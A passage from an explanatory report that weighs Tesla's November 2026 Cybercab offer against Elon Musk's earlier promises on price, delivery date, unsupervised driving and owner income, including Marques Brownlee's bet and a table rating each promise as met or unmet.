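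The cost of damage to the Cybercab itself is harder to recover. When a defective product damages only itself, Texas law generally limits the buyer to claims under the warranty and the contract. Her insurer, having paid $11,000, could take over her claim against Tesla, but it would face the same limits. It may decide the claim isn't worth pursuing and raise her premium instead, so she could end up paying for a mistake made by Tesla's software.

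Tesla could remove much of this uncertainty by accepting responsibility in the contract for crashes its software causes. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that Volvo would do so for its self-driving cars. Muller, who had Tesla's sales agreements, found it unclear how liability would be split between Tesla and the owner.

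## How the offer compares with Tesla's earlier promises

At $29,990, the Cybercab meets Tesla's best-known promise about it, a price below $30,000. But Elon Musk also described a car that anyone could buy and then send out to earn money. The November offer is open only to invited buyers, and it doesn't allow them to earn money with the car this way. Musk and other Tesla executives restated the plan several times between 2024 and 2026, so whether the offer matches their promises depends partly on which statement it is compared with.

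### The 2024 presentation

Musk said "You will be able to buy one" when he presented the Cybercab at Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024. He expected "the cost to be below $30,000", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Elon Musk Confirms Cybercab Deliveries Under $30,000 Before 2027*. According to TechSpot, he also said owners could put the car on Tesla's Robotaxi network and earn money while they slept or worked, and he did not mention a subscription.

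Reports differ on what Musk promised to do before 2027. Malik writes that Tesla was to sell the car for under $30,000 by then. In Carscoops' *Tesla May Be About To Lose A Bet* (2026), the deadline applies to high-volume production. Tesla could meet that deadline by building cars only for its own fleet, so by the second account Musk had not yet given a date for private sales.

Musk admitted at the time that he tends to be "a little optimistic with timeframes". Electrek's *Tesla fans think this reviewer will have to shave his hair* lists examples going back to 2015, when he expected full autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls, and in 2019 he promised robotaxis by 2020. Tesla's first robotaxis began operating in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor.

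### The February 2026 confirmation

The first production Cybercab left the line in Texas on 17 February 2026. That week, someone on X asked Musk whether Tesla would sell the car to customers for $30,000 or less before 2027. He answered "Yes", according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Confirms $30,000 Cybercab Sales Set to Begin Before 2027* (2026).

This is the clearest promise in the series because it combines a price, a customer and a deadline. Drive Tesla Canada describes the question slightly differently, as a reminder that both a customer delivery and the $30,000 price had to come before 2027. If Musk agreed to that, Tesla has to deliver a car in 2026, not just take orders.

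Nine months before Tesla announced a monthly fee, CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Will Sell Cybercab to Customers for $30,000* pointed out that a buyer would need to subscribe to an unsupervised version of FSD, which Tesla would first have to offer. People who follow the company closely could therefore expect a fee, though the 2024 presentation alone gave no reason to expect one.

### The October 2026 target

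On Tesla's earnings call of 21 October, Lars Moravy said "we're trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year" (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). This was less definite than Musk's "Yes" in February. Moravy also said that Tesla would start small.

It was unclear who these customers were. Reuters reported that Tesla aimed to start public sales, while Moon (2026), in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, understood that Tesla wanted to sell to other transport companies. Moon's reading was reasonable because Tesla had been collecting inquiries from commercial buyers since September. The November invitations were for "personal use", which showed that Tesla also meant to sell to private buyers.

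Answering the same question, Tesla said that unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars in the middle of 2027. Dow concluded that anyone who bought a Cybercab in 2026 would have a car with neither a steering wheel nor the software to drive itself. The November offer greatly weakens this objection, because Tesla now says private Cybercabs will drive themselves wherever its Robotaxi service does. The 2027 date therefore apparently applies to Tesla's other models.

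### Marques Brownlee's wager

After the 2024 event, the reviewer Marques Brownlee said there was "just no way" Tesla would have the car out for $30,000 before 2027, and promised to shave his head on camera if it did. Musk staked nothing, and Carscoops calls the bet one-sided. Brownlee plans to donate to cancer research in January whether he wins or loses.

When Musk replied "Yes" in February, he accepted two conditions, that Tesla deliver the car to a customer and that it meet the price, both before 2027. Malik reports that Brownlee gave a fuller version in a later video, saying the car had to ship "to regular people like you and me". Malik does not date the video, so Musk may have accepted the bet before Brownlee used those words.

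When the invitations went out in November, Brownlee said he would not have to shave his head, because Tesla had delivered no cars, only invited customers could order, and the car could not leave Tesla's zones. He conceded that the bet had not covered the zone limit. Musk wrote on X, "He's a chicken," and Brownlee replied by posting his own confirmed order.

Nine days later, Renesis reported that Brownlee would "honor the spirit of the bet" if the car shipped by December. He seems to have dropped his objection to the invitations, so delivery is the only condition left. Malik thinks Musk would win if even one car were delivered to a customer before the end of the year.

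That customer could be Brownlee himself, who ordered a car partly to test the bet and would then lose his hair. But he had "regular people" in mind, and a YouTube star with a personal invitation is hardly one of them, so a delivery to an unknown buyer in Austin would settle the bet more convincingly.

Musk brought the bet up again at the shareholder meeting on 3 December. *Elon Musk promises Tesla will ‘sell a few Cybercabs this month’* (Renesis, 2026) reports that he linked the December sales to a bet by "a certain individual" and added, "I hate losing bets". According to 凤凰网, Musk joked that if he were Brownlee, he would choose to shave his head for the internet traffic.

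Lellouche (2026), in *« Je déteste perdre des paris »*, takes the remark seriously and writes that Musk is hurrying the first deliveries to win the bet. The evidence for this is mixed. Musk had promised sales in 2026 long before the meeting, and Moravy gave investors the same target without any reported mention of Brownlee. But Tesla is planning deliveries for the same month in which it expects to finish software that owners need, and a few weeks' delay would do it little harm apart from losing the bet. Buyers would be better off with a car delivered in January with well-tested software than one delivered on 30 December to meet a deadline.

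### The promises one by one

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. Several of the answers depend on how one reads the promise.

| Promise | Status | On what reading |
|---|---|---|
| Price below $30,000 | Met | Counting the purchase price, before tax and the subscription |
| On sale before 2027 | Met | If taking paid orders counts as selling |
| Delivered before 2027 | Undecided | Tesla has until 31 December to hand over a car |
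| Anyone can buy one | Unmet | Partly met if it is enough that some private buyers can |
| Drives without supervision | Undecided | Tesla's own Cybercabs do; no private one has yet |
| Owner can travel freely | Unmet | If buying a car implies being able to take it anywhere |
| Owner can earn money | Unmet | Tesla may allow it later |
| High-volume production before 2027 | Partly met | Tesla has the factory capacity but does not run the line every day |

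#### Price

Americans normally quote car prices before tax, so it would be unfair to include tax when comparing the Cybercab's price with Tesla's earlier promises. Texas's 6.25% tax on car sales brings the price to about $31,864.

The mandatory subscription is harder to leave out of the comparison. The second month's fee brings the owner's total spending on the car and subscription past $30,000, to $30,289 before tax. At the $115 a month that Musk prefers, the total would still be $30,105.

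It makes more sense to add five years of subscription fees to the price of a Cybercab than five years of gasoline to the price of a Toyota, because a Cybercab owner has to buy the driving software from Tesla at whatever price it sets, while a Toyota owner can choose between gas stations. A listener at the 2024 event could reasonably have expected the software to come with the car, which had no other means of driving, or at least to be available for a single payment, as FSD still was on Tesla's other cars.

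Musk has also spoken of a running cost of roughly $0.20 a mile, according to Tesla North. At 10,000 miles a year, the current subscription alone costs about 36 cents a mile. An owner would have to drive almost 18,000 miles a year to bring the fee down to 20 cents a mile, before paying for energy and insurance. Musk may have meant the estimate for taxis, which cover far more miles than private cars.

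#### Date and delivery

If "sell" means taking a customer's order and deposit, Tesla met its deadline on 13 November, seven weeks early. But most people would say they had bought a car only once they had received it, and according to Drive Tesla Canada, the February exchange explicitly required delivery.

People could still argue about whether a December handover kept Tesla's promise. Suppose Tesla gives a customer the car on 29 December, but the software that gets it out of trouble is late and the car stays in the driveway until February. Tesla would have delivered a Cybercab for under $30,000 in 2026, and Brownlee would probably have to shave his head, even though the customer would not yet have a usable car.

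A delay of a few weeks past the deadline would matter much less to buyers than to the outcome of the bet. Tesla's earlier autonomy forecasts were often wrong by years.

#### Open sale or invitation

When Musk said "You will be able to buy one", he seemed to be addressing the general public, and Renesis understood him to mean that anyone could buy the car. So far, only people Tesla has invited can order one for personal use. Musk expects wider sales in 2027, so he has effectively ruled out an open sale before the deadline.

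Carmakers often start with a small group of customers. Tesla would fulfill its promise, though late, if it opened orders to everyone in the spring, but not if buyers still needed invitations a year from now.

#### Driving without supervision

Tesla's own Cybercabs carry passengers in Austin and Dallas with no human supervisor in the car. Tesla has therefore built the driverless car that Musk described, though not yet for private use.

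Tesla has not finished the software for recovering a stuck car, and this is the remaining doubt. For now, Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Electrek argued in February that remote supervision would not work for large numbers of privately owned cars.

A car can receive remote help and still be unsupervised. A level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, but a person may sort out the situation afterwards. The first owners will find out how often the Cybercab needs remote help. If Tesla's staff had to watch each private car continuously, or step in on every other trip, it would be hard to call the car unsupervised.

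#### Freedom to travel

None of the reports of the 2024 event quotes Musk as promising that a Cybercab could go anywhere, or as saying that it would work only in certain zones. He told people they could buy a car, and most people assume they can take a car they own to another city.

His November post about nationwide availability gave no date. Even with nationwide sales, owners might not be able to drive between cities, since Tesla could open a zone in every large city and leave out the highways that connect them.

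#### Income for owners

The offer differs most clearly from the 2024 presentation on whether owners can earn income from the car. It bans commercial use, which TechSpot calls "a clear break" from the original pitch.

The ban also means that buyers in 2026 can't use fares to offset the subscription. Thirty $10 fares a month would cover the $299 fee if the owner kept all the money, though Tesla would presumably take a share. Someone who heard the 2024 pitch might have expected fares to cover much of the car's upkeep.

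Elluswamy gave the second quarter of 2027 as a possible date for admitting customers' cars to the network. That date may come from the October call, for which Dow reports the same quarter. As Dow describes it, Tesla was talking about when customers' cars would drive unsupervised. They have to do that before they can work as taxis, but Tesla might still not let them join the network. Buyers who are counting on the income therefore have reason to be cautious about the date.

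### Whether Tesla kept its word

Tesla's supporters have a good case on the price. Brownlee and many others doubted that the company could sell this car for $30,000, and two years later it is taking orders at $29,990. There was reason to doubt the target, since the Cybertruck cost much more for its range than Tesla had announced, according to CleanTechnica. Klender, writing for the Tesla-friendly site Teslarati, calls the Cybercab's price a "bargain price". Fans have been pressing Brownlee to honor his bet.

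Electrek had already answered this argument in February. It thought Tesla could probably deliver a few Cybercabs to devoted fans in Austin by the end of the year, for use only in a limited area, but that the only purpose would be to prove Musk right. It compared this to Tesla's "autonomous delivery", in which a new car drove itself to its buyer, and said Tesla had done that only once.

The forecast was close to what Tesla now plans: a small number of cars, selected buyers, deliveries starting in Austin, and use only inside Tesla's zones. But Electrek was too confident when it told readers they would almost certainly never see Brownlee with a shaved head, because by December it had become quite likely that they would.

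Lellouche similarly criticizes the December plan, writing that the first customers will not be able to do much with the car. That exaggerates the limits in Austin, where the zone is large enough for many people's daily trips. The criticism is fairer for a car delivered before the recovery software works.

If Tesla delivers even one car this month, Musk will have kept his February promise, which covered only a price, a customer and a date. It would be unreasonable to add conditions to it now. The 2024 presentation promised more, and critics are right that the offer falls short of it.

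Suppose two people watched it and each set aside $30,000. One lives in Austin and wanted an inexpensive car to take her to work. She can have roughly that if she gets an invitation and can afford the subscription. The other lives in Denver and planned to let the car earn money while he slept. He cannot use a Cybercab at home, and even if he moved to Austin and received an invitation, he would need Tesla's permission to carry paying passengers.
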